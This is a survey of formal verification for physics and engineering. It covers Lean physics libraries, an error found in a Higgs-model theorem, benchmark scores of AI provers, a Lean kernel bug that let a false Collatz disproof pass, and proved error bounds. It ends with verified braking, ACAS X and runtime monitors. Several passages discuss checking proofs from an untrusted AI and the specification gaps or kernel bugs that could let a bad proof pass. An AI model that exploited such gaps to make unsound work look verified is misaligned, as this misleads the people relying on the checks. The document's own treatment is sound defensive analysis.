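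The largest physics library in Lean began in 2024 as a project to formalize results from high-energy physics (*HepLean*, 2024). *Formalization of physics index notation in Lean 4* (2024) added the index notation used in relativity, so that physicists can write expressions such as R_μν much as they do on paper. The developers later renamed the library PhysLean, and by April 2026 they had merged it with Lean-QuantumInfo, a quantum information library, to form Physlib. The hardest theorem from Lean-QuantumInfo concerns how quickly one can tell quantum states apart by measuring many copies. Its original proof had a gap, and the people who formalized a newer proof in 2025 had to fix small imprecisions in that one too.

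Contributors to Physlib start where a physicist's paper would start and derive the consequences, as Tooby-Smith (2026) explains in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*. They do not try to derive all of physics from one set of axioms, but someone can later derive a starting point from something deeper. Douglas and colleagues worked in a similar way on the free quantum field. Their first release assumed three mathematical theorems, including one guaranteeing that suitable probability distributions over fields exist. They and other contributors have since proved or avoided all three, so the result now depends only on Lean and Mathlib.

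### An error in a Higgs model

The Standard Model has one Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. A popular extension, the two-Higgs-doublet model, has two. The model makes sense only if its potential energy has a lower limit, since otherwise the fields could release energy without end. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a theorem about when such a limit exists, and it became a standard reference. The theorem turned out to be false, though Tooby-Smith had chosen it for Physlib because it seemed easy to formalize and unlikely to be wrong.

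The potential can be written as

V = K·J₂ + K²·J₄,

where K measures the overall strength of the fields, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on their direction. The 2006 condition ensures that V has a lower limit in each direction separately. But there are infinitely many directions, and the limits can get lower and lower from one to the next. The simpler function b⁴ − ab shows how. Along any straight line b = ra, it equals r⁴a⁴ − ra², which eventually rises as a grows, or stays at zero if r = 0. But if b stays at 1, the function is 1 − a, which falls forever. The correct condition requires J₄ ≥ 0 everywhere and a single constant c such that J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ in every direction where J₂ is negative. The lowest value of V is then at least −c.

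The error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and Tooby-Smith expects it to matter little for later work. It is apparently the first non-trivial error that formalization has exposed in a physics paper. Since this was also one of the first physics research papers that anyone tried to formalize, Tooby-Smith worries that many others contain errors. One paper is too small a sample to estimate how many, although the Lean proofs about density functionals also contradicted a published theorem.

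### Why the famous equations are not enough

Davis (2018) argues in *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics* that physics could not be formalized by taking its most famous equations as axioms and proving everything else from them. Davis calls this plan the "tee-shirt model", after the shirts that display such equations. One minor reason it would fail is that the printed equations are incomplete. Newton's formula Gm₁m₂/r² does not specify the direction of the force, that forces from several bodies add up, or that a particle exerts no force on itself.

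Davis's main objection is that the equations do not describe how their terms relate to measurements. In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravity between lead balls by hanging two of them from a wire and observing how far it twisted. The force was about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ newtons. He found the wire's stiffness by timing its oscillations, then calculated the force from the angle of twist. A formal version of this argument would state the law of gravity in one line. Most of the rest would describe the apparatus, with assumptions such as that the wire resists in proportion to the twist, the rod holding the balls stays straight, and the balls' masses have not changed since they were weighed. A mathematician could define a "Cavendish wire" as one that resists in proportion to the twist, but someone would still have to show that the wire in the laboratory meets that definition.

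Physicists also take steps that are not deductions. They assume that nothing outside their description affects the result, and they ignore small quantities without proving that their effects are small. They choose a different idealization for each purpose. A pendulum's string can be treated as a weightless line of fixed length in one calculation, but the twisting of the wire is essential in Cavendish's experiment. In the talk slides *Proof Verification Technology and Physics*, Davis (2017) estimates that formalizing college physics would be orders of magnitude more work than formalizing college mathematics.

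Approximations are dangerous if someone writes them as equations. For small swings of a pendulum, physicists replace sin θ with θ. As an axiom, sin θ = θ contradicts the definition of the sine, so Lean could then prove anything, including that every action is safe. The correct statement is an inequality,

|sin θ − θ| ≤ |θ|³/6,

which allows an error of about 0.7 percent at 0.2 radians. Every later step of the proof has to include this error. The famous equations also contradict each other. Newton's formula for momentum is mv and Einstein's is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), and for an object with mass both can hold only if it is at rest. Each formula therefore needs a stated range of validity and an error margin, which textbooks often leave to the reader's judgement.

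AI has made part of Davis's pessimism outdated. In 2018 Davis thought that formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, would take an impossible amount of expert labour, but in 2026 the AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it. The objection about measurement still stands, because more proofs cannot show that a particular wire obeys a formula.

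### Textbook problems in Lean

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 200 physics statements for AI models to prove, 104 at college level and 96 from competitions. Each statement includes the relevant physical laws as assumptions. In one problem, an object's position after t seconds is 3t² − 2t metres. The theorem assumes the formula for constant acceleration, ½at² + v₀t, and concludes that a is 6 metres per second squared and v₀ is −2 metres per second. The proof only has to compare the two formulas, because whoever wrote the statement had already done the physics by choosing the constant-acceleration formula.

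The benchmark comes with a support library called PhysLib, which is separate from Physlib despite the similar name. It treats lengths, times and masses as different types of object, so Lean rejects adding metres to seconds. This catches mistakes but also creates work. For example, someone has to prove that a speed multiplied by a time has the units of a length, and PhysLib includes conversions for this purpose.

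Li and colleagues gave each model sixteen attempts per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved the most statements, 39.5 percent with PhysLib in its prompt and 7.5 percent without it. Claude Sonnet 4 proved 34.5 percent with the library and 2 percent without. The best of the small models trained to write mathematical proofs reached 14.5 percent. None of the three large commercial models proved any of the 34 hardest statements. The large effect of the library suggests that unfamiliar definitions caused many of the failures. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), but the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

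### Four questions about an AI-written proof

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) compares this with Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI generated 13 million lines in 11 days. The Lean proofs of blow-up in fluids followed within days. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check a paper in Lean.

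Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to judge such proofs in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it really prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

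To illustrate the first question, Buzzard gives Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles because it only defines the statement and does not prove it. Anyone who tried to write a proof would soon find this mistake. But trying to write a proof would not reveal that a statement is weaker than intended, since a weaker statement is usually easier to prove.

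OpenAI's October release shows how often code and paper can differ. According to the Xena Project post, it contained 722 papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

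Compiling can also take a lot of memory. Buzzard's computer ran out while compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to provide a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The third question is necessary because code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof, marked with the word "sorry", or add new axioms. A built-in command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, so a reader can detect both. For a proof about a machine, this list could include an axiom that the brakes never fail.

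Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on a website, written by AI models, that applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26. But thirteen statements on the site had gone beyond what the files proved, which no kernel could have detected.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

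Buzzard's fourth question became urgent in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI help, that the conjecture is false. This was the invalid proof that got past both Lean's kernel and the independent Rust checker, nanoda. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and that Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

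The bug in Lean's kernel involved definitions of new data types. The kernel rewrites some of these into a simpler form before checking them. If a definition had an unused parameter, the rewriting removed the parameter, so the kernel never checked it. Kumar's proof contained an invalid expression in such a parameter. Lean's ordinary interface would have rejected it, but a program can send definitions directly to the kernel. Nanoda did check the parameter, but the week-old version that Kumar used accepted the invalid expression. A third kernel, Lean4Lean, had copied the official kernel's method and had the same bug.

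Paulson (2026), the creator of Isabelle, uses the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* to question the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with a specialized AI had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore help, but less than a simple calculation suggests. If two kernels each accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their bugs were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. But someone who deliberately looks for a bad proof that both accept can succeed much more often than that.

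*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them. One of these, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect it, so the developers also made a version in Rust. Some circularity remains because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a false theorem would now have to get past several quite different programs.

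### Checking what a statement means

No matter how reliable kernels become, they cannot check whether a formal statement is the one its author intended. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave it to people to manage.

Mathlib's conventions can make a formal statement about physics mean something unintended. Mathlib gives every function a derivative at every point, using 0 where no true derivative exists. Suppose a safety specification defines a cart's speed as the derivative of its position and requires that it never exceed 10 metres per second. A cart that stands still, instantly jumps 100 metres and then stands still again would satisfy this requirement, because its speed is 0 before and after the jump, and 0 by convention at the moment of the jump. The specification must therefore also require that the true derivative exists. Similarly, Mathlib defines 1/0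 as 0, so a direct translation of Newton's law of gravitation gives zero force between two point masses in the same place.

Some statements depend on so many definitions that they take a lot of work to read. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently needs over 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib. Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's proof works, since the theorem would probably be false if the definitions were wrong. Proving a safety theorem doesn't provide the same evidence that its specification is correct, because a mistake that makes the specification too lenient also makes the theorem easier to prove.

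AI can help with this checking. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare one lemma in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper with the Lean code, and it found a mismatch in under four minutes. But they also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the text can be ambiguous. As with other undecidability theorems, people can still check a particular statement. A verifier for an untrusted AI also cannot depend on that AI's own reading of the specification.

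Li and colleagues had one expert write each of their textbook statements and at least two others check it. Establishing that OpenAI's first formal theorem about Yang-Mills theory was too weak took a committee of five physicists. Libraries such as Physlib reduce this work, because people can check a definition once and reuse it in many proofs. But AI models are now producing definitions faster than people can read them. Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library that contains Axiom's theorem, already has over three million lines, more than Mathlib. Writing proofs has become much easier, but experts still have to check that a statement has its intended meaning, and to check a statement about a machine, they have to understand both Lean and the machine.

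## Numerical solutions with proved error bounds

Most equations that engineers use have no formula for their solutions. A computer can approximate a solution, but an ordinary simulation doesn't guarantee how large its error could be, and a safety proof needs that bound. Mathematicians can now prove such bounds for many systems with a few variables and for some partial differential equations, which involve derivatives in space as well as time. In chaotic systems, the bounds soon become useless for predicting the exact state, but it may still be possible to prove that the system stays within safe limits.

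### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. To add two intervals, the computer adds the lower ends and the upper ends, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. Because a computer keeps only about 16 digits, it rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. With three digits, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334]. The final interval therefore contains the exact answer, however many times the computer rounded.

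The intervals can become much wider than necessary. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x(1 − x) is never more than 0.25. Interval arithmetic multiplies [0, 1] by [0, 1] and returns [0, 1], because it treats the two appearances of x as unrelated. Splitting [0, 1] into 100 pieces and treating each separately lowers the upper bound to 0.255. Rewriting the formula as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)² lowers it to exactly 0.25. Much of the work in these proofs is this splitting and rewriting.

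### Enclosures for differential equations

Suppose x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x². We guess that x stays in [1, 1.2] for the next 0.1 time units. Its growth rate would then lie in [1, 1.44], so x could reach at most 1.144, which is inside the guessed interval. To pass 1.2 in that time, x would have to grow faster than it can while inside the interval. The solution therefore exists for 0.1 time units and ends between 1.1 and 1.144. The exact value is about 1.111, and shorter steps would give tighter bounds.

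This check cannot step past a blow-up. From a value x, the solution blows up after time 1/x, and no guess works for a step longer than 1/(4x), so each step covers at most a quarter of the remaining time.

With several variables, the enclosure is usually a box, and boxes fit rotating motions badly. If a motion turns a square of starting states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around the result is √2 times as wide. After eight such steps, the states are back where they began, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Two remedies are to split any box that grows too large and to use shapes that can tilt with the motion.

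### The Lorenz attractor

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a very simplified model of the atmosphere:

x′ = 10(y − x),  y′ = 28x − y − xz,  z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

In simulations of the Lorenz equations, almost every trajectory ends up circling two lobes, switching between them irregularly, and trajectories that start close together soon separate. Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, proved that the exact solutions also behave this way.

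The proof follows trajectories from one crossing of the plane z = 27 to the next. The program starts with one rectangle in that plane, with sides of 1/128, and encloses every trajectory that starts there until the trajectory returns to the plane. It then adds every rectangle the enclosure touches to a list and repeats the process for each new one. The list stopped growing at 7,260 rectangles, and the symmetry of the equations gives a mirror-image set. Together, the two sets form a trapping region, meaning that a trajectory starting there can return to the plane only inside the region.

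To prove chaos, the program also tracks how small displacements grow. Tucker found places where a trip back to the plane shrinks them in every direction. But trajectories reach these places only after passing close to the origin, where displacements grow greatly. Over stretches of at most 31 returns, displacements always grow by a total factor of more than 2.79.

The origin is an equilibrium, and some trajectories take infinitely long to approach it, so a step-by-step method would never finish there. Inside a small cube around the origin, Tucker replaced the step-by-step computation with formulas he derived by hand. The program ran on 20 computers for about 100 hours.

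A proof of this kind depends on the program being correct, and Tucker later found and fixed some bugs in his. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, therefore wrote a new solver, proved it correct in Isabelle, and used it to recheck Tucker's results, grouped into 400 larger rectangles. The recheck took about 132 hours of processor time, compared with 30 for Tucker's program on a different machine. Less than a tenth of the formal development is specific to the Lorenz equations, so most of it can be reused for other systems.

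Parts of the argument remain outside the formal proof. Immler assumes the bounds for the cube around the origin, whose derivation fills more than 24 pages of Tucker's article, and does not formalize the final steps from the computed bounds to chaos. Isabelle also translates the solver into ordinary code and runs it, rather than checking each arithmetic operation in its kernel, which would be slow. Nobody has verified the translator.

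### A verified program for a vibrating string

Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012), in *Trusting Computations*, verified an existing C program that simulates waves on a string with fixed ends. The program stores the string's height at evenly spaced points and computes each new height from earlier ones:

new = 2·now − before + a·(left − 2·now + right), with a = (cΔt/Δx)².

Here c is the wave speed, Δt the time step and Δx the distance between points. "Left" and "right" are the current heights of the neighbouring points.

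The result has two errors. The discretization error comes from replacing a continuous string with separate points, and it is at most C(Δx² + Δt²), where the formal proof supplies the constant C. The rounding error comes from the computer's limited digits. A simple bound on it doubles at every step, and would exceed the height of the wave itself after about 50 steps. Boldo and colleagues proved that most of the rounding errors cancel, leaving at most

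78 · 2⁻⁵³ · (k + 1)(k + 2)

after k steps. For a wave of height 1, this is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ after a thousand steps and 0.009 after a million. A finer grid therefore reduces the discretization error but raises the bound on rounding, and the best guarantee comes from a grid somewhere in between.

The proof also shows that the program never crashes, for example by reading outside its memory. It uses the proof assistant Coq and several automatic provers. The program is a few tens of lines long, but the proof is over 16,000 lines long and took several months. One lemma, about how a single disturbance spreads, is proved only on paper. The theorem assumes that the exact solution is smooth, and it covers the C code but not the compiler or the processor.

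Because of the labour involved, Boldo and colleagues did not plan to repeat the exercise for other equations. They hoped instead for more general results, such as the Lax equivalence theorem, which gives the conditions under which numerical methods for linear equations converge. *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes* (2021) later formalized this theorem. Labour is also much less of an obstacle now that AI models can write long formal proofs.

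### From an approximate solution to an exact one

The bound for the string holds for every run of the program. Checking a single result after computing it usually gives a much tighter bound. *Oscillatory motion to collision and infinity* (2026) studies a small body moving under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon, and uses an interval version of Newton's method to check its computed results.

The equation cos x = x, which has no simple formula for its solution, illustrates the method. Let f(x) = x − cos x, and consider the interval from 0.7 to 0.8. At the midpoint, f(0.75) is about 0.0183, and the slope of f is between 1.644 and 1.718 throughout the interval. Any zero in the interval must therefore lie between 0.0106 and 0.0112 below the midpoint, which places it in [0.7388, 0.7394]. Because this range is inside the original interval, where the slope bounds hold, f does reach zero there,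 and because f is increasing, it does so only once.

The same idea works when the unknown is a whole function. A common method writes the function as a sum of infinitely many waves, and the computer stores the sizes of finitely many. *Rigorous Validation of Cusp Bifurcations of Stationary Periodic Patterns* (2026) gives a standard test for whether an exact solution is nearby. Write the equation as F(x) = 0, let x̄ be the approximate solution, and let A be an approximate inverse of the derivative DF(x̄). The computer then has to bound three quantities. Y bounds the size of A·F(x̄), which is roughly the correction that x̄ still needs. Z₁ bounds the size of I − A·DF(x̄), which measures how far A is from a true inverse. Z₂ bounds how quickly A·DF changes as one moves away from x̄. If some distance r satisfies

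½Z₂r² − (1 − Z₁)r + Y < 0 and Z₁ + Z₂r < 1,

then exactly one solution lies within r of x̄.

*Computer-assisted proofs for the many steady states of a chemotaxis model* (2023) applies a test of this kind to a model of cells that move in response to a chemical. For one steady state, Y is 2.405 × 10⁻⁸, Z₁ is 0.031 and Z₂ is 36,100. With r = 2.52 × 10⁻⁸, the three terms of the first inequality are about 0.001, −2.441 and 2.405, in units of 10⁻⁸. Their sum is negative, so an exact steady state lies within r of the numerical one.

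Some of the 2026 proofs about fluids use the same approach. Cadiot, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) prove that weak solutions need not be unique, using a three-dimensional flow with rotational symmetry. The computed flow fails to satisfy the equations by at most 6 × 10⁻¹², and the inverse magnifies errors by at most 164. The product is 9.84 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the nonlinear terms add almost nothing, so an exact flow lies within 10⁻⁹ of the computed one. The error in the equations is a tiny difference between much larger terms, so the program combines those terms algebraically before bounding the result. Otherwise the intervals would be far too wide.

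The test does not depend on where x̄ and A came from, so an untrusted AI could supply both, and a verifier would only need to check the bounds.

### Patterns that evolve in two dimensions

The Ohta-Kawasaki equation describes how a molten polymer separates into patterns when its molecules consist of two different blocks. In *A simple rigorous integrator for semilinear parabolic PDEs*, van den Berg and Breden (2026) proved that, for one starting state in one dimension, the exact solution stays within 9 × 10⁻⁷ of the computed one forever.

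In *Rigorous integration of semilinear parabolic PDEs*, Lessard and Takayasu (2026) studied two starting states in two dimensions, both close to a uniform mixture. In the simulations, one develops into stripes and the other into spots. Lessard and Takayasu proved that the exact solution from each state exists for all time and eventually remains within a known distance of the computed pattern.

The method uses interval arithmetic to enclose a finite number of waves. The equation damps the infinitely many shorter waves quickly enough that a general bound covers them. To carry errors through many time steps, the program multiplies the matrices for the separate steps before taking absolute values, which lets errors of opposite sign partly cancel. For example, contributions of 0.5 and −0.4 add to 0.1, but their absolute values add to 0.9. Errors shrink near a stable pattern, so the program can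 treat all the remaining time as one infinitely long step.

Lessard and Takayasu did not prove that the solutions settle into an exact equilibrium, but a safety proof would seldom need that. A more serious limitation is that they consider only mirror-symmetric patterns. A real material always has small asymmetries, and these might grow.

### How the cost grows with dimension

Resolving 100 wavelengths takes about 100 coefficients in one dimension, 10,000 in two and a million in three. The approximate inverse A is a matrix with a row and a column for each coefficient, so it takes up about 0.8 gigabytes in two dimensions and about 8 terabytes in three. Van den Berg and Breden note that computing and storing this matrix is often the practical bottleneck, and their method for evolving solutions avoids it.

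Error bounds can be proved for some two-dimensional problems. *Proving symmetry of localized solutions and application to dihedral patterns* (2025) limits its calculations to about 100 frequencies in each direction and proves that an exact pattern lies within 8 × 10⁻⁵ of a computed one. Three-dimensional proofs often rely on symmetry to remove a dimension, as the Navier-Stokes example does. Turbulent flow around an aircraft is far beyond current methods. By a standard estimate, even a simulation without proved error bounds would need more than 10¹³ grid points to resolve every eddy around a small plane's wing.

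Covering a region with boxes has the same problem. With 100 divisions per variable, a plane needs 10,000 boxes, which is why reducing a three-dimensional motion to crossings of a plane helped Tucker. A robot arm with six joints has 12 variables (six angles and six speeds) and would need 10²⁴ boxes.

### The prediction horizon of a chaotic system

In the Lorenz system, small errors grow on average like e^(0.9t). A starting error of 10⁻⁶ reaches 0.1 when

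t = ln(0.1/10⁻⁶)/0.9 ≈ 12.8.

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the horizon by only ln(1,000)/0.9, or about 7.7 time units. Doubling the original horizon would take a measurement 100,000 times as precise.

Better proof methods cannot change this, because the exact solutions separate and a valid enclosure must contain all of them. In practice, wrapping makes the enclosure grow even faster. More computing power helps only if the starting state is known exactly. *A comment on the arguments about the reliability and convergence* (2014) reports a Lorenz trajectory up to time 1,000, confirmed with 800-digit arithmetic. This is strong evidence but not a proved enclosure. Over that time, errors grow by a factor of about 10³⁹¹, so predicting a physical system equally far ahead would require measuring its starting state to nearly 400 digits, whereas measuring a one-metre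 length to the width of an atom gives about ten.

Model error, such as a small force missing from the equations, keeps introducing new errors, which grow like errors in the starting state.

### Proving that a system stays in a safe region

A safety proof often does not need to predict where the system will be, only that it will never reach certain states. For the Lorenz equations, a few lines of algebra can prove this for all time. Let

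V = x² + y² + (z − 38)²,

which is the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). Along any trajectory, V changes at the rate

−20x² − 2y² − (16/3)·z(z − 38),

because all the terms containing xy or xyz cancel. On the sphere of radius 40 around that point, this rate is below −119 everywhere. Every trajectory that meets the sphere is therefore moving inwards, so a trajectory that starts inside can never leave. If the system is dangerous only when x exceeds 45, it is safe forever, even though nobody can predict x at time 50 from an ordinary measurement.

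The proof also holds when the model has large errors. Suppose the true velocity of the state differs from the velocity given by the equations by up to 1.4 units in any direction. This changes the rate of change of V by at most 2 × 40 × 1.4 = 112, so V still falls everywhere on the sphere. An error of that size would make a prediction of the state useless almost at once. Engineers use similar functions in proofs about controllers.

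This method also avoids dividing the state space into boxes, since the computer only has to check an inequality. The hard part is finding a suitable V, and an untrusted AI can do that. Checking the inequality can still take a lot of computation when there are many variables, although writing an expression as a sum of squares is a quick way to prove that it is never negative.

How useful the result is depends on which values of x are dangerous. The ball of radius 40 is too large for proving that x stays below 25, although a tighter region might be enough. No region would be enough for proving that x stays below 15, because typical trajectories repeatedly exceed that value. To keep x below 15, an engineer would have to change the system, for example by adding a controller.

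## Verified physical systems in use

Researchers have proved safety theorems about hybrid systems such as computer-controlled robots, trains and aircraft. The theorems cover narrow tasks with few variables, such as keeping two aircraft apart. The problems found so far were mostly in the assumptions or in components the theorems did not cover, rather than in the proofs.

### Differential dynamic logic

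Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a language for stating and proving theorems about hybrid systems, called differential dynamic logic. A model in this language is a short program. It can set a variable, test a condition, choose between alternatives, follow a differential equation for a while, and repeat any of these steps. The model can leave some choices open, such as when another driver will brake. The formula

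P → [α] Q

means that if P holds at the start, then Q holds after every possible run of the program α, whatever those choices turn out to be.

A program that repeats has infinitely many runs, so a proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. The prover must check that the invariant holds at the start, remains true through each round of deciding and moving, and implies safety. To check that moving preserves it, the prover compares rates of change, as in the simple braking proof. If the invariant is a statement about polynomials, an algorithm can decide whether a given differential equation preserves it.

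KeYmaera X, the prover for differential dynamic logic, has a core of under 2,000 lines of code. Researchers have proved in Isabelle and Coq that the logic's rules are sound. But KeYmaera X passes questions about real-number arithmetic to Mathematica or Z3, and users have to trust the answers to the harder ones.

### Braking with a delay and uncertain brakes

Suppose that the cart's brakes slow it by somewhere between 4 and 6 metres per second squared, and that its computer checks the distance to the wall only every 0.1 seconds. Let d be that distance and v the cart's speed. At each check, the computer can let the cart coast or apply the brakes, but it may choose coasting only if

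d ≥ 0.1v + v²/8.

The first term is the distance the cart covers before the next check. The second is its stopping distance with the weakest brakes the model allows, v²/(2 × 4). The safety theorem is

d ≥ v²/8 → [(decide; move)∗] d ≥ 0,

where the star means "repeat any number of times". The "move" step lasts at most 0.1 seconds and follows d′ = −v and v′ = −a, where a is 0 for coasting and between 4 and 6 for braking. The speed v never goes below zero.

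The invariant is d ≥ v²/8, which means that the cart still has room to stop. It holds at the start by assumption, and it implies d ≥ 0 because v²/8 is never negative. Coasting preserves it because the cart uses up at most 0.1v of the distance, which the test has set aside. During braking, d − v²/8 changes at the rate

−v + 2va/8 = v(a/4 − 1),

which is never negative when a is at least 4. The cart therefore never hits the wall, even if the braking rate keeps changing within its range.

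At 10 metres per second, the cart may coast only if the wall is at least 1 + 12.5 = 13.5 metres away. With instant reactions and a braking rate of exactly 5 metres per second squared, 10 metres would be enough. The proof accounts for the uncertainty with 3.5 metres of margin, 1 for the delay and 2.5 for the brakes. A distance sensor error of up to 0.2 metres would add another 0.2 to the margin. As a result, the cart often stops earlier than it needs to. For example, if the brakes achieve 6 metres per second squared, it would stop within 8.3 metres once braking begins.

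This proof does not use the upper limit of 6, but the limit matters if a second cart follows the first at the same speed. In the worst case, the leader stops in 8.3 metres and the follower in 13.5, so the gap between them must be at least 5.2 metres.

### The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

ACAS X is the US Federal Aviation Administration's successor to the collision-avoidance system required on large passenger aircraft. It gives the pilot vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses this advice from a huge table of scores, which was not designed with a proof in mind. An optimization program calculated the scores by weighing the risk of collision against the disturbance to the pilot.

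In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first proved, for each kind of advice the system gives, that following it prevents a collision from any position in a certain safe region. They then checked whether the system's advice table gives each kind of advice only inside its safe region, instead of trying to verify the table directly. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 152 metres of each other horizontally and 30 metres vertically.

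The model assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot's own aircraft also keeps a straight course when seen from above, but it can change its rate of climb. For most advice, the model assumes the pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of g or more.

For example, suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, and one pilot is told to climb at 7.6 metres per second (1,500 feet per minute) or more. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft reaches this rate after about three seconds. After that, its total climb is at least 7.6t − 11.8 metres, where t is the number of seconds since the advice. This exceeds 30 metres after about 5.6 seconds. The advice is safe if the aircraft take longer than that to come within 152 metres horizontally. At a closing speed of 300 metres per second, they must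 start more than 1.8 kilometres apart. The theorem covers every height, speed and kind of advice in the model, and a slower reaction shrinks the safe region.

Because the safe regions are formulas, checking a point in the table takes only arithmetic. Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 2.3 percent of them, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the check but some other advice would have passed. The remaining 97.7 percent includes points where no advice could pass, such as when the aircraft are already too close, so not all of it was proved safe.

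Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, checked about 196 billion points at which the system had not yet given the pilot an instruction, and counted points with no provably safe advice separately from counterexamples. With a three-second delay, about 15 billion points were counterexamples and nearly 12 billion had no provably safe advice. The table's advice was proved safe at the remaining points, about 86 percent of the total.

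In one counterexample, the aircraft are 1.2 kilometres apart and the intruder is 370 metres higher. The pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 15 metres per second and the intruder is descending at the same rate, so they would pass about 300 metres apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys, the aircraft levels off, and 22 seconds later the intruder passes within about 20 metres vertically. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system. They had independently found a similar case through simulation.

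Many counterexamples are less serious than this one. The model requires each piece of advice to be safe if the pilot follows it forever, but the real system can change its advice a few seconds later. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed one such correction, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how they assumed the pilot would behave. They turned some of the remaining counterexamples into test encounters for the developers. Not all of the remaining counterexamples are dangerous, because the model's safe regions leave out some safe positions.

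The check covers the points in the table but not the values the system interpolates between them, and it ignores adjustments the system makes in flight, for example near the ground. It also assumes that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder may make the worst possible moves. They proved that the pilot can still avoid a collision, but only if the intruder's acceleration stays below a limit. No such theorem is possible without a limit, because a more agile aircraft could always force a collision.

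All this took a lot of work, even though the model has only three changing quantities: horizontal distance, relative height and relative climb rate. The arithmetic involved 18 variables, including constants and auxiliary quantities, and simplifying it took most of the effort. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human work at hundreds of hours and presents a method that automatically derives explicit formulas for such regions.

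### Runtime monitors

A proof about the table's points does not correct errors in the table. One of the remedies Jeannin and colleagues proposed was to check each piece of advice in flight and replace it if it falls outside the safe region. ModelPlex, a method based on this idea, derives such checks from a safety proof and also produces a proof that the checks are correct (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016).

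A ModelPlex monitor compares each of the controller's decisions and the machine's measured motion with what the verified model allows. If either comparison fails, a simple fallback takes over, such as full braking. The controller itself can be an unverified neural network, because the fallback can override its decisions.

For the cart, the first check is that the controller coasts only when d ≥ 0.1v + v²/8. The second might be that 0.1 seconds of braking lowers the speed by 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second. If ice on the track reduces that drop to 0.3, the monitor detects at once that the brakes are weaker than the model allows, but this may be too late. The fallback uses the same weak brakes, so a cart that started braking 12.5 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second will still hit it at 5 metres per second.

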